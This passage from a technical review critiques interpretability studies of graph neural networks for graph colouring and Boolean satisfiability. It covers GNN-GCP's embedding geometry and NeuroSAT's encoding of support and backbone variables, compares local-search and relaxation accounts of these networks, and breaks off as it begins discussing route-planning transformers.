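Shoham and colleagues obtained the trained weights and studied only the three-colour problem. They ran the network for up to 150 rounds, applied k-means with three groups after each round, and stopped when the groups formed a legal colouring. This happened for only about 5% of the 3-colourable graphs, although the network's yes-or-no accuracy was 75% to 82% on graphs like those it had trained on. The network seems to usually output yes without having a colouring that k-means can find. Lemos and colleagues had already suspected that it outputs yes once the number of conflicts falls below some threshold.

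Shoham and colleagues collected 100 successful and 100 failed runs. Half of each set used random graphs and half used planted instances, with 45 to 1,000 vertices. They projected the embeddings onto PC1 and PC2, the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. In all 100 successful runs, the vertices formed a triangular shape with three branches from a common centre and one colour in each branch. This shape did not appear in the failed runs. In the successful runs, it appeared partway through, and later rounds adjusted the vertices within it.

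They also defined the confidence of a vertex as its average distance from its neighbours in the embedding space:

*conf(v) = average of |h(v) − h(u)| over all neighbours u of v*

The table gives the main results. All rows are averaged over runs, and all but the last are also averaged over rounds. A rank correlation of 100% means the vertices have the same order under both quantities. Low confidence means the bottom 20% of vertices, and high confidence means the top 30%.

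| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of confidence with support | 84% | 93% |
| Conflicts among edges between low-confidence vertices | 82% | 93% |
| Conflicts among edges between high-confidence vertices | 26% | 38% |
| Rank correlation of average confidence with round number | 86% | 76% |

They derive a two-phase account from these results, in which the network first commits to colours for the vertices with high confidence and high support, then places the rest around these anchors. Throughout both phases, it keeps moving vertices away from their neighbours. This would resemble Alon and Kahale's algorithm, which keeps the well-supported colours and works out the others afterwards.

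These numbers are averages over all rounds, though, so we can infer little from them about the order of events. To show that there are two phases, we would need to record when each vertex takes on its final colour and check whether well-supported vertices do so earlier. The supposed anchors are also less reliable than the account suggests. A random 3-colouring leaves about 33% of edges in conflict. In successful runs, 26% of high-confidence pairs were in conflict, which is only slightly better than chance, and in failed runs the rate was slightly worse than chance. Some of these conflicts must come from early rounds, when the colouring is still poor.

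The rise in confidence over time is also weak evidence. Lemos and colleagues write that all vertices start from the same embedding. In that case, the distance between any two vertices starts at zero and has to grow, whether or not they are neighbours. Shoham and colleagues do not report whether neighbours move apart faster than other pairs, which would be informative.

### How much follows from the definitions

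K-means gives nearby vertices the same colour, so a vertex that lies close to its neighbours tends to share their colour. It then has few neighbours in the other classes, and so has low support. Some correlation between confidence and support is therefore unavoidable, whatever the network has learned.

For example, suppose every vertex has four neighbours and sits exactly on one of three corners, each one unit from the others. Neighbours of the same colour are then at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, so confidence is the share of neighbours with a different colour. A red vertex with three red neighbours and one blue has confidence 1/4 and support 0. If it has two blue and two green neighbours, its confidence is 1 and its support is 2.

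Now leave out the network and assign the colours by chance. Let each neighbour share the vertex's colour with some fixed probability, and otherwise have either of the other two colours with equal probability. Counting all the cases gives these rank correlations:

| Probability that a neighbour has the same colour | Rank correlation of confidence with support |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 63% |
| 1/3 (random colouring) | 56% |
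| 1/10 | 41% |
| 0 (legal colouring) | undefined, because every vertex has confidence 1 |

So a completely random colouring already produces a correlation of 56%.

The conflict rates follow even more directly from the definitions. In the random colouring, when both ends of an edge have at least three neighbours of their own colour and the two ends have no neighbour in common, 96% of edges are conflicts. When both ends have at most one neighbour of their own colour, 7% are. This gap is wider than the trained network's, 82% against 26%, and it arises because low confidence in this example just means having many conflicts. The trained network's gap is therefore no evidence that it uses confidence to avoid conflicts.

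The example does not fully explain the measured correlations of 84% and 93%, which are well above 56%. Real graphs also have vertices of many different degrees, which should weaken the automatic correlation because support grows with degree and an average distance does not. However, real embeddings are spread out instead of sitting on three points, and the example does not show how that affects the correlation. Running the same measurements on GNN-GCP with random weights would test this, but Shoham and colleagues report no such baseline. They also report no ablation or other intervention, so the study does not show that the network uses support.

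The correlation is indirect evidence even of encoding. Unlike a probe's output, confidence also depends on the neighbours' embeddings and on which vertices are neighbours, which the researchers took from the graph. The correlation could therefore be high even if a vertex's own 64 numbers contained no information about its support. Shoham and colleagues also say that they explored a wide range of concepts and describe the ones that worked best, which makes a high correlation for support somewhat less surprising.

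### Three vertices of degree 8

Better evidence comes from a single plot of one successful run, in which Shoham and colleagues marked three vertices with degree 8 and support 4, 1 and 0. The one with support 4 lies closest to a corner of the triangle, while the other two lie near the centre. Neither degree nor conflicts can explain the difference, because all three vertices have the same degree and a legal colouring has no conflicts. In the example with exact corners, all three would have had the same confidence.

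The positions also differ from those that plain repulsion would produce with embeddings rescaled to length 1. If the three corners are at distance 1 from the centre, a red vertex with four blue and four green neighbours ends up at the red corner, 1.73 from all eight. One with eight green neighbours ends up directly opposite the green corner, at distance 2 from its neighbours. Plain repulsion would thus give the vertex with no support the higher confidence, but the plot shows the reverse.

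Averaging over the possible colours gives the right order. The vertex with eight green neighbours could be red or blue. If its embedding is the average of those two corners, it lies halfway along the straight line between them, 1.5 from green, and has lower confidence than the well-supported vertex. Belief propagation treats undecided vertices similarly, keeping a probability for each colour. Shoham and colleagues stress the similarity to semidefinite programming and leave a comparison with belief propagation to future work, but belief propagation looks like the closer match on this point.

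This evidence comes from only three vertices in one graph. It would be easy to repeat the comparison on thousands of vertices by taking legal colourings, grouping the vertices by degree, and training a probe to predict each vertex's support from its own embedding. If the probe succeeded within each group, and was much more accurate than one trained on an untrained network's embeddings, we could be fairly confident that training had led the network to encode support.

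### What the triangle shows

The triangle is less distinctive than it looks, because any three cluster centres lie in a plane. If the clusters are far apart compared with their own width, PC1 and PC2 will span roughly that plane, and the plot will show three groups in a triangle. A run counts as successful only when k-means finds three groups without conflicts, which is much more likely when the embedding has three clear clusters. Successful runs are therefore more likely to show triangles. They don't have to, since k-means could also find a legal colouring in looser groups spread over many dimensions. That this never happened in 100 runs is a real finding, although Shoham and colleagues identified the shapes by eye and do not say how much of the variation the two components capture.

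A triangle does not identify the semidefinite solution either. In that solution, the colours are 120 degrees apart as seen from the origin, but three perpendicular vectors of equal length also appear as an equilateral triangle after principal component analysis, which subtracts their average. GNN-GCP may not be able to produce the 120-degree arrangement. A standard LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, but GNN-GCP's LSTM uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If ReLU acts on the output, as it usually does when it replaces the standard function, no embedding has a negative entry and no two embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart. Measuring the angles from the origin would show which arrangement the network has.

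GNN-GCP also trained on graphs that need more than three colours, which allows another test. Four equally distant clusters form a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions, and five need four dimensions. If the triangle reflects a general method, each additional colour should add one important component. Lemos and colleagues plotted three graphs that need four colours, but only in two dimensions.

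### Why failed runs show a stronger correlation

The correlation with support was higher in failed runs (93%) than in successful ones (84%), although one might expect the opposite if support helped the network to find colourings. Shoham and colleagues reply that failed runs go wrong at the rounding stage. In their explanation, embeddings that are not restricted to a triangle can spread more freely over many dimensions and so follow support more closely, but k-means can no longer turn them into three legal colour classes. They compare this with the semidefinite relaxation, where rounding can fail in the same way.

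The example above suggests a simpler explanation, though this one may still be right. The automatic correlation falls as the colouring improves, from 63% when two thirds of the neighbours share a vertex's colour to 41% when one tenth do. Once no conflicts remain, they can't contribute to the correlation. Failed runs have more conflicts, so they should show a higher correlation than successful runs even if the network encodes support equally well in both. Comparing successful and failed runs when they have the same share of conflicts could separate the two explanations. If a gap remained, the number of conflicts could not explain it.

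Some runs may fail for reasons unrelated to either explanation. If all vertices do start from the same embedding, two adjacent vertices with no other neighbours will receive identical messages in every round. Their embeddings never differ, k-means always gives them the same colour, and the run can't succeed. A random graph with 1,000 vertices and an average degree of 2 contains about 18 such isolated pairs, even though any child could colour them. (The pseudocode in *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning* gives each vertex its own random start, contrary to the text, and this would remove the problem.)

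### The density scale

Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable, because some of the graphs may not have been 3-colourable. Shoham and colleagues write that their random graphs have cn edges, where n is the number of vertices and c is 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 or 4.5. They chose these values to stay below 4.69, which they cite as the point where random graphs stop being 3-colourable. But Zdeborová and Krząkała, their source for this threshold, define c as the average degree. *How many colors to color a random graph?*, a review of the physics approach to the problem, likewise gives 4.69 for graphs with cn/2 edges. Since every edge has two ends, an average degree of 4.69 means only about 2.34 edges per vertex.

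Taken literally, four of the six settings lie beyond the threshold. Dubois and Mandler, in *On the non-3-colourability of random graphs*, proved that large random graphs with at least 2.4682 edges per vertex almost surely have no 3-colouring. Even the smallest graphs at c = 3, which have 45 vertices and 135 edges, are rarely 3-colourable. Each has about 3 × 10^21 possible colourings, and the probability that a given one has no conflicts is at most about 3 × 10^−25, so fewer than one such graph in 1,000 has a legal colouring.

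This matters most for the breakdown by density, where the "dense" group runs from c = 2.5 to 5:

| | Sparse, successful | Sparse, failed | Dense, successful | Dense, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with support | 88% | 97% | 88% | 93% |
| Conflicts, low-confidence pairs | 66% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Conflicts, high-confidence pairs | 32% | 44% | 24% | 31% |

If the scale is read literally, the dense group should contain almost no successful random graphs, yet the table has a column for successes in that group. The only planted graphs in that range have 45 vertices and an edge probability of 0.3, or about 4.5 edges per vertex. If these graphs fill the column, the table compares successes on graphs built to have a colouring with failures on graphs that mostly have none.

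More likely, c is the average degree and the description of the graphs is wrong. The dense group would then have average degrees from 3 to 4.5, just below the threshold, where colourings exist but can be hard to find. This would fit both the stated aim and the successes on dense graphs. Counting the edges in graphs generated by the published code would settle the question.

The answer also affects the main results. If the literal scale is correct, at least about two thirds of the failed runs on random graphs involved graphs with no legal colouring, so no rounding method could have made them succeed. The difference between successful and failed runs would then partly reflect whether a legal colouring existed.

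A separate limitation is that the planted graphs, which make up half of the data, are all denser than the hardest ones. Their average degrees range from 9 to more than 500, while *A study of tabu search for coloring random 3-colorable graphs* cites an estimate by Petford and Welsh that such graphs are hardest to colour near an average degree of 5.3. The correlation also seems weaker for the planted graphs. It averages 84% over all successful runs but 88% in both density groups, so if those groups contain only random graphs, the planted ones must average around 80%.

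### Networks trained to keep neighbours apart

Most later colouring networks are poor tests of whether a network can rediscover support independently, because their designers build the relevant quantities into the training. In *Graph Coloring with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, Schuetz, Brubaker and colleagues (2022) trained a network to output a probability for each colour at each vertex. For every edge, the training penalty multiplies the two ends' probabilities for each colour and adds up the products. The total is the expected number of conflicts if every vertex draws its colour independently. When training adjusts one vertex, the penalty for each colour is the sum of the neighbours' probabilities for that colour, so the training signal includes the expected number of neighbours with each colour.

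Vanderbush and Weber (2026), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Approximate k-Coloring with Recursive Warm Starts*, build on this method and add another idea from hand-made algorithms. A graph is k-colourable exactly when its k-core, the part left after repeatedly deleting vertices with fewer than k neighbours, is k-colourable. They therefore penalise conflicts between high-degree vertices more heavily. With five colours, on random graphs with 200 vertices and an average degree of 10, weighting by the third power of the degree reduced the average number of conflicts from 8.6 to 5.4. They also found that it helps to start the vertices with perpendicular embeddings, which makes them as distinct as possible, whereas GNN-GCP starts every vertex with the same embedding.

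Le and colleagues go further and use contrastive training to impose the geometry. One variant gives each colour its own line and makes the embeddings of adjacent vertices perpendicular. If there are three colours and all vertices of a colour point the same way, a two-dimensional plot of this arrangement would show an equilateral triangle much like GNN-GCP's.

One of their theorems also helps to explain where support can show up. Suppose that vertices of the same colour all have the same number of neighbours in each other colour class. If the embeddings have already collapsed onto one point per colour, gradient descent keeps them there. In such a graph, all vertices of a colour have the same support, so differences within a cluster cannot encode it. When the counts vary, gradient descent may push vertices of the same colour in different directions, so exact collapse need not last. Any trace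 of support in a legal colouring must therefore lie in the spread within each cluster, which is where the three vertices of degree 8 differ.

Imposing the geometry produces fast but approximate colourings. Le and colleagues trained networks only on cycles of 50 to 200 vertices and tested them on cycles of about 7,000. The networks took less than 0.1 seconds per graph. They typically used three or four colours, where two or three are enough, and left around 1% to 2% of edges in conflict. Methods that optimise each graph separately did not finish within 15 minutes, but on smaller graphs they needed fewer colours than the networks. On a standard set of colouring benchmarks, the version with the perpendicular lines was competitive but never the best.

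A colouring network whose training objective specifies the geometry in advance would help calibrate the measurements on GNN-GCP. No one appears to have repeated the GNN-GCP analysis on another colouring network, and Shoham and colleagues list as an open question whether the same behaviour occurs with other architectures and training objectives.

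## A network trained on Boolean satisfiability: from concepts to a written algorithm

The group that examined GNN-GCP, a graph-colouring network, had earlier studied NeuroSAT, a network for Boolean satisfiability, in more depth. They tested five concepts instead of one, trained smaller versions of the network, and wrote its behaviour down as a short algorithm resembling WalkSAT. Other researchers explain the same kind of network as continuous optimisation, closer to a semidefinite relaxation than to a search that flips variables. Both explanations fit most of the measurements, which leaves the question of which observations could distinguish them.

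### How NeuroSAT learned to search

*Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability* (Bünz and Lamm, 2017) trained graph networks to label formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) then introduced NeuroSAT. NeuroSAT's designers made each training pair by adding random clauses to a formula until a conventional solver found it unsatisfiable, then negating one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. Clauses varied in length, averaging slightly more than four literals. NeuroSAT trained on millions of these formulas, with 10 to 40 variables each, and ran for 26 rounds on every one.

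On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT's answer was right 85% of the time. It correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. Clustering the literal embeddings into two groups gave a correct solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, so the embeddings contained a solution for almost every correct "yes". This makes NeuroSAT a much better subject to study than GNN-GCP, whose embeddings contained a legal colouring only about 5% of the time.

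NeuroSAT's output is an average of one number per literal. For several rounds, nearly all these numbers are weakly negative, which indicates "unsatisfiable". If the network finds a solution, they become strongly positive within a few rounds, which indicates "satisfiable". Otherwise they stay weakly negative. The network solves more formulas when it runs for longer. Among satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in about four times as many.

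Whether a network learns to search in this way depends partly on its training data. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small, fixed contradictions. That network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by learning to recognise the three contradictions rather than by searching.

### Two directions out of 128

Shoham and colleagues posted their analysis of NeuroSAT, *Concept Learning in the Wild*, in December 2024, and no later version seems to have appeared. They ran the trained network for 500 rounds on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. There were three sets:

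- sparse random formulas, with 0.5 to 1.6 clauses per variable
- dense random formulas, with 3.75 to 4.25 clauses per variable, just below the point (about 4.26) where large random formulas stop being satisfiable
- planted formulas, with 4.5 to 15.5 clauses per variable

NeuroSAT's training formulas were far smaller than the random formulas and had clauses of mixed lengths, although the researchers describe the random formulas as matching its training. Any regularity they found therefore extends well beyond the formulas NeuroSAT was trained on.

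For each formula and round, they computed the covariance matrix of the literal embeddings, which records how the 128 numbers vary together. They averaged these matrices over all rounds and all formulas in a set and took the two leading eigenvectors as PC1 and PC2. PC1 accounts for about 90% of the variance and PC2 for about 8%. They did the same for the clause embeddings.

These percentages are not very surprising, because the network has mostly settled by round 30, and 94% of the rounds in the average come from its settled state. In that state, true and false literals form two distant clusters, so PC1 dominates for the same reason that the colouring plots showed triangles. The arrangement of the literals along PC1 is more informative than these percentages.

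### Assignment and support

The first concept is the assignment. Shoham and colleagues call a literal true if its PC1 value is positive, and count a contradiction when a variable and its negation have PC1 values with the same sign. Contradictions affected 7.3% of variables in sparse formulas, 3.2% in dense ones and 2.0% in planted ones. The sparse rate is higher partly because many variables in sparse formulas appear only negated or only unnegated, so the opposite literal has no clauses to determine its PC1 value. At the end of the run, the decoded assignment satisfied every planted formula and every random formula with up to 3.8 clauses per variable, but only 67% of random formulas at 4.0 and 43% at 4.25.

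Support is easy to compute once true and false literals are separated. If true literals are at +1 and false ones at −1, a clause with three literals receives a sum of −3, −1, 1 or 3 when it has zero, one, two or three true literals, respectively. A sum of −1 means that a single variable supports the clause. If clauses with that sum send back a 1, and clauses with more true literals send back a 0, the values each true literal receives add up to its support.

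The clause embeddings contain something like this signal. Clauses with one true literal tend to have positive PC1 values, and clauses with more tend to have negative ones. Among supported clauses, 61% had positive values in sparse formulas, 89% in dense ones and 97% in planted ones. The figure for sparse formulas is close to the 50% expected by chance. All three percentages leave out unsupported clauses, so a network that gave every clause a positive value would score 100%. They therefore mean little without the share of unsupported clauses that are also positive. Shoham and colleagues do plot one formula in which the groups look distinct.

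For literals, they list a range of PC1 values for each level of support and the share of literals that fall in that range. The table gives the results for dense formulas, ignoring the sign of PC1. A failed run is "close" if its final assignment differs from a solution in about 1% of the variables, and "far" if it differs in more than 10%.

| Support | PC1 range | Solved | Failed, close | Failed, far |
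|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.5 | 81% | 60% | 46% |
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 84% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 92% | 76% | 61% |

Literals with support 0 have a separate range of values, while the ranges for the other three support levels overlap so much that a literal at 2.7 could belong to any of them. The embedding therefore separates variables that can flip without breaking any clause from the rest, but gives little information about how many clauses the other flips would break. Shoham and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions are unnecessary for a solver. The levelling-off might also come from the LSTM units, whose bounded outputs flatten any large sum.

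The table doesn't control for how often each variable appears, so some of the match could reflect that alone, just as degree can be mistaken for support in colouring. Each formula has so many variables that it would be easy to compare ones that appear equally often.

### What failed runs add

Shoham and colleagues take the decline from solved runs to close failures to far failures as a sign that NeuroSAT needs support. But the appendix swaps the two support-0 figures for failed runs, giving 46% for close failures and 60% for far ones. With those values, there is no steady decline for support-0 variables, which matter most to a local search.

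The appendix order may well be the right one. The group also trained two simpler networks, and in both the support-0 figure was higher for far failures (95% against 49%, and 57% against 46%). In the first network, only 6%, 1% and 0.4% of literals with support 1, 2 and 3 fell in their ranges after a far failure, so nearly all the literals must have been close to the centre, whatever their support. The embeddings seem never to have spread out, rather than spreading out in a way that got support wrong.

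The ranges also seem to come from successful runs, so accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on other runs. Literals near the centre have no reliable truth value, so any support computed from their decoded values is also unreliable.

In the colouring study, the relation with support was stronger in failed runs than in successful ones, and the group attributed this to the rounding step. Here the relation is weaker in failed runs, and they conclude that support is necessary. Both explanations are possible, but if either pattern can be taken as evidence for support, a difference between successful and failed runs is weak evidence that the network uses it.

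### Backbone variables

A variable belongs to a formula's backbone if it has the same value in every solution. To test whether NeuroSAT detects such variables, Shoham and colleagues took planted formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses. They picked three backbone variables and added one clause that is false whenever all three have their required values, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. The embeddings of those three variables then appeared between −2 and 2 on PC1, where variables without support lie. When they chose three variables outside the backbone instead, the formula stayed satisfiable and the effect did not appear. They checked 100 plots by eye and saw the same pattern in all of them.

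They also ran NeuroSAT on benchmark formulas with 100 variables, 30 to 90 of which were in the backbone. Every unsolved formula had at least one backbone variable with a PC1 value between −2 and 2, and no solved formula did.

The benchmark result mostly repeats the finding about support. A backbone variable has the same value in every solution, so it can't have support 0 in any of them, because flipping it would then give another solution. A network that encodes support will therefore keep backbone variables out of the central zone once the formula is solved, even if it doesn't encode the backbone itself. Showing that it does would require comparing backbone variables with others that have the same support.

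The added clause is a more interesting test because it shows the effect of changing the input. In a planted formula, three sevenths of the clauses have exactly one true literal, so at 15 clauses per variable the average support is about 6.4. The belief-propagation total derived earlier is support minus false clauses, so one false clause would lower the average total only from about 6.4 to 5.4. Yet the three variables moved close to zero, so a false clause seems to count for much more in NeuroSAT than a supporting one.

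Even so, the network may not have identified the backbone, because a rule about false clauses would predict both outcomes. The three variables are exactly the ones in the only false clause, and WalkSAT would pick from the same three. If the new clause contains non-backbone variables instead, the network can satisfy it with a few flips, and then no false clause remains to single out any variables.

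### Majority vote and appearance counts

The majority vote, a popular starting point for SAT heuristics, makes a variable true if it appears more often unnegated than negated. Shoham and colleagues report that NeuroSAT's assignment after the first round matches the majority vote, with an average difference of 0.0 in all three sets.

The architecture almost guarantees this. In NeuroSAT, all literals start with the same embedding. If every clause has three literals, all clauses are identical after their first update, so the first sum a literal receives depends only on how many clauses it appears in, like a node's degree in a graph. Decoding compares a variable's two literals, so if PC1 rises or falls steadily with the count, the result must be the majority vote or its opposite. Training determines which, by making the more frequent literals start on the side that will later mean "true".

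At 4.1 clauses per variable, about 11% of variables appear equally often with and without negation, so their two literals have identical embeddings after the first round. The network can't favour either value for these variables, so the perfect match must depend on how the researchers' code breaks ties.

The last concept is the total number of times a variable appears. On a plot of PC1 against PC2, the literals form an arch, and variables with different counts lie on slightly different curves. The researchers fitted a curve to each group and checked how many variables were closest to their own group's curve. For dense formulas, this held for 83% of variables that appear once, 49% of those that appear twice, 65% of those with three to five appearances and 76% of those with six or more. The first round supplies these counts anyway, so their still being readable after 500 rounds is more notable.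 However, the researchers did not test an untrained network, which might preserve the counts just as well.

### Sixteen entries and two smaller networks

The group borrowed two more tests, minimality and teachability, from the work on chess concepts. For minimality, they kept only the 16 largest of the 128 entries in PC1 and PC2, set the rest to zero, and repeated the measurements. The results for contradictions and clause support are almost identical to the earlier ones. The group describes all the results this way, but the first assignment now differs from the majority vote in 14% to 20% of variables.

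This procedure changes only the direction along which the researchers read the embeddings. NeuroSAT still runs with all 128 numbers. When one direction accounts for 90% of the variance, many of those numbers rise and fall together, so a small subset can approximate the rest. The information may therefore be highly redundant rather than minimal. Setting the other 112 numbers to zero in every round would test whether the network still works without them.

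*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) provides better evidence that a small embedding can be enough. Its simplified NeuroSAT reached 85% accuracy with only 16 numbers per embedding. The size needed depends on the network's design, though. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of a different version rose from 78% with 16 numbers to 87% with 64.

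To test teachability, Shoham and colleagues built two simpler networks. The first replaces the LSTM units with a plain recurrent update and trains on the usual yes-or-no answers. The second, the student, also removes the clauses' memory of earlier rounds and has 91% fewer weights and biases than NeuroSAT. The student failed to learn from yes-or-no answers, so they trained it to reproduce NeuroSAT's embeddings. They compressed both networks' embeddings from 128 numbers to 64 and penalised the differences between them over 50 rounds. Without the compression, training did not converge.

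The text describes the accuracy of both networks as identical to NeuroSAT's, but the appendix shows otherwise for random formulas:

| Clauses per variable | NeuroSAT | Plain recurrent network | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

All three solve nearly all the planted formulas. On the hardest random formulas, the student solves well under half as many as its teacher. The student's embeddings show support about as clearly as NeuroSAT's, so whatever the student failed to copy matters for solving hard formulas, but these measurements of support don't capture it.

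The experiment also resembles the chess test only loosely. Schut and colleagues taught one concept at a time, whereas this student learned to copy whole embeddings. NeuroSAT's embeddings correlate with support, so a good copy's embeddings will too, whether or not support helps solve formulas. A closer equivalent would train one student to predict each variable's support and another to predict an irrelevant quantity, then compare how many formulas each solves.

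### NeuroSAT as pseudo-code

Shoham and colleagues then combine the concepts into what they call a textbook version of NeuroSAT:

1. Start from the majority vote.
2. In rounds 1 to 30, compute the support of every variable.
3. In each round from 31 to 500, pick a variable at random, with probabilities that favour low support, and flip it.
4. Return the final assignment.

They base this on three observations. All the concepts are readable by round 30, and after that only literals with PC1 values between −2 and 2 change, and fewer than two variables flip per round on average. They estimated the flip probabilities for support 0, 1 and 2 from 100 runs.

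The researchers caution that the pseudo-code captures guiding principles and is not an exact copy. The biggest gap is in step 2. In the first 30 rounds, NeuroSAT flips tens of variables per round and makes most of its progress towards a solution, but the researchers make no claim about what guides it during this phase. Computing support takes only a couple of rounds once there is an assignment, so NeuroSAT must also be doing something else in those 30 rounds.

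Step 3 describes flips with probabilities, but NeuroSAT makes no random choices, so the same formula always produces the same sequence of flips. The probabilities summarise which variables flipped across many runs. The network must have some definite way of choosing one unsupported variable over another, and the pseudo-code leaves it out. Only literals near the centre flip, but any gradual process would show the same thing, because a PC1 value has to pass through zero to change sign. The group does not report running the textbook version, so it is unclear how much of NeuroSAT's performance that version reproduces.

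They did test a new heuristic that it inspired, SupportSAT-01. With probability 2/3, it flips a random variable that has support 0 and appears in some false clause. With probability 1/3, it flips a variable with support 1. On 40 random formulas with 1,500 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable, it converged about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT. It also beat WalkSAT++, a variant that always flips an unsupported variable if it can. All three heuristics started from the majority vote, and NeuroSAT was faster than all of them.

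This result is useful but narrow. It covers one problem size and one density, and the researchers tuned WalkSAT's share of random moves only in steps of 0.1. Support wasn't new either, because it is the same quantity as WalkSAT's break count. NeuroSAT's contribution was a two-to-one ratio between flips that break no clauses and flips that break only a few. An ordinary parameter search might also have found that ratio, so the speed-up doesn't show that NeuroSAT works like the heuristic.

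### The same kind of network as a relaxation

Hůla and colleagues start by asking what moves the embeddings from round to round, which the pseudo-code leaves open. In their account, the network places each literal in a continuous space and gradually moves it to satisfy more clauses, as a solver for a semidefinite relaxation would. Reading off the truth values at the end is then the rounding step.

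Several experiments support the general picture. When the researchers removed the network's output layer and classified formulas only by how cleanly the literals split into two clusters, accuracy stayed at 85%. True literals from different formulas also gathered in the same region of the space, and false ones in another. The relaxation similarly has a fixed vector that stands for "true".

Their version of the network starts from random embeddings, and different starts often lead to different solutions. On satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, the network solved 80% with one start and 89% with the best of 32 starts. They then added decimation, a step from belief propagation that fixes the variables whose embeddings lie closest to the average "true" or "false" position, simplifies the formula and runs the network again. With 16 starts and one decimation step, the network solved 94%.

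The most direct test used several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause, for which the relaxation is simple to write down. After each round, the researchers computed the relaxation's objective from the network's embeddings. The objective rose over the rounds and levelled off somewhat below the value a dedicated solver reached. When they continued the optimisation from the network's final embeddings, the gap closed in most cases. The largest changes involved the vector for "true", which the researchers had estimated themselves, so part of the gap may come from that estimate.

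Under the relaxation account, the objective should rise, but it would also rise for almost any competent solver. When all vectors sit at two opposite points, the objective equals the number of satisfied clauses, so it would rise for WalkSAT too if its successive assignments were written as such vectors. A more specific test would check whether each literal's vector moves in the direction of the objective's gradient, including in rounds when no truth value changes.

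The link to belief propagation is looser. On the 40-variable formulas, belief propagation solved 42%, while the network solved 80% from a single start. On formulas from logical circuits, belief propagation solved 0.5% and the network 85%. Selsam and colleagues had found a similar gap with survey propagation, a relative of belief propagation. It solved none of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode small graph problems, while NeuroSAT solved 85%. These networks are not running the standard algorithms, though they could have learned an improved version, which is what *NSNet* was designed to be.

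The semidefinite account also needs a correction. A semidefinite program is convex, so a solver can't get trapped in a solution that is only locally best. The networks trained by Mojžíšek and colleagues do get trapped, and reach different answers from different random starts. The researchers themselves conclude that the network optimises some non-convex objective that resembles a relaxation. This fits the evidence better but is a weaker claim, since nobody has written the objective down. Hůla and colleagues likewise say that the precise mechanism is still unknown.

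### Where local search and relaxation disagree

WalkSAT changes one variable at a time, whereas a relaxation changes all of them together. Li, Guo and Si decoded the assignment after every round for several networks in *G4SATBench* (2023), a benchmark of graph networks for SAT. In the early rounds, many variables flipped at once and the number of false clauses fell quickly. Later, the flips nearly stopped. They compare this to GSAT, a greedy local search, but note that GSAT flips one variable at a time and breaks ties at random. They also found that the networks can settle on an assignment that leaves some clauses false and then barely change it. WalkSAT makes random flips to avoid this, while a gradual optimiser without randomness would be expected to get stuck.

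The early rounds thus fit relaxation better, while the later ones fit both accounts, because an optimiser close to a stable point also changes few variables. NeuroSAT might do both, first spreading the literals by something like relaxation and then repairing what is left one or two variables at a time, which is the only part the pseudo-code describes.

NeuroSAT and WalkSAT also differ on symmetric formulas. WalkSAT solves (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) with at most one flip, but NeuroSAT can never solve it, because the embeddings of the four literals start out equal and stay equal, like those of the isolated pairs of vertices in colouring. Random starting embeddings, as in the version by Hůla and colleagues, remove this obstacle. Unlike local search, which makes random moves, these networks can only get randomness from their starting embeddings.

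The accounts also differ on what a solver keeps between steps. WalkSAT keeps only the current truth values, from which it can recompute every break count. In a relaxation, how far each literal has moved also matters. Mojžíšek and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this difference, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained a network that works in stages. After each stage, it converts its output to plain truth values, with some random noise, and starts the next stage from those. They tested it on formulas with 100 variables, keeping the total at roughly 300 rounds. Accuracy was 68.7% with 15 stages of 20 rounds and 76.8% with 6 stages of 46 rounds. Half the formulas were unsatisfiable and automatically counted as correct, so the network solved about 37% and 54% of the satisfiable ones, respectively.

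The network therefore did considerably better when everything except the truth values was discarded less often, as the relaxation account predicts. Some loss would also occur if the network were doing local search, since each restart adds noise and the network needs a round or two to recompute support. This network also differs from NeuroSAT in that it learned from solved examples.

One could run a cleaner version of this experiment on NeuroSAT itself by stopping it at round 15, replacing each literal's embedding with the average "true" or "false" embedding, resetting the LSTM memory to matching averages, and letting it continue. If NeuroSAT is a local search, it should recover within a few rounds and then flip much the same variables as before. If it is closer to a relaxation, it should lose much of its progress and often end at a different assignment.

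A second test needs no change to the network. WalkSAT's break count is support alone, whereas the belief-propagation total subtracts the false clauses that contain the variable. A solved formula has no false clauses, so the two are equal there, and the successful runs that gave the clearest results for support can't separate them. The test could instead use variables from the middle of a run, all with support 2 and the same number of appearances, and compare those in no false clause with those in one or two. If their PC1 values are the same, the embedding encodes WalkSAT's quantity. If the values move towards zero as false clauses accumulate, it encodes something closer to the belief-propagation total. The experiment with the added clause suggests that the values would move towards zero.

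## Route-planning networks: probes, feature dictionaries and ablation

The evidence that the colouring network and NeuroSAT encode support is mostly correlational. Researchers studying route planning have gone further: they trained probes on three well-known networks, deleted parts of the embeddings and measured the effect on performance, and broke down a fourth network's embeddings into a dictionary of features. They looked mostly for geometric concepts, such as the distance between two cities or whether a city lies on the outer boundary of the map.

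### Three routing networks

AM, POMO and LEHD are transformers that build a tour one city at a time. Each transformer layer updates a city's embedding with a weighted combination of the other cities' embeddings, using weights computed by trained functions. This operation, called attention, amounts to message passing on a graph that connects every city to every other.

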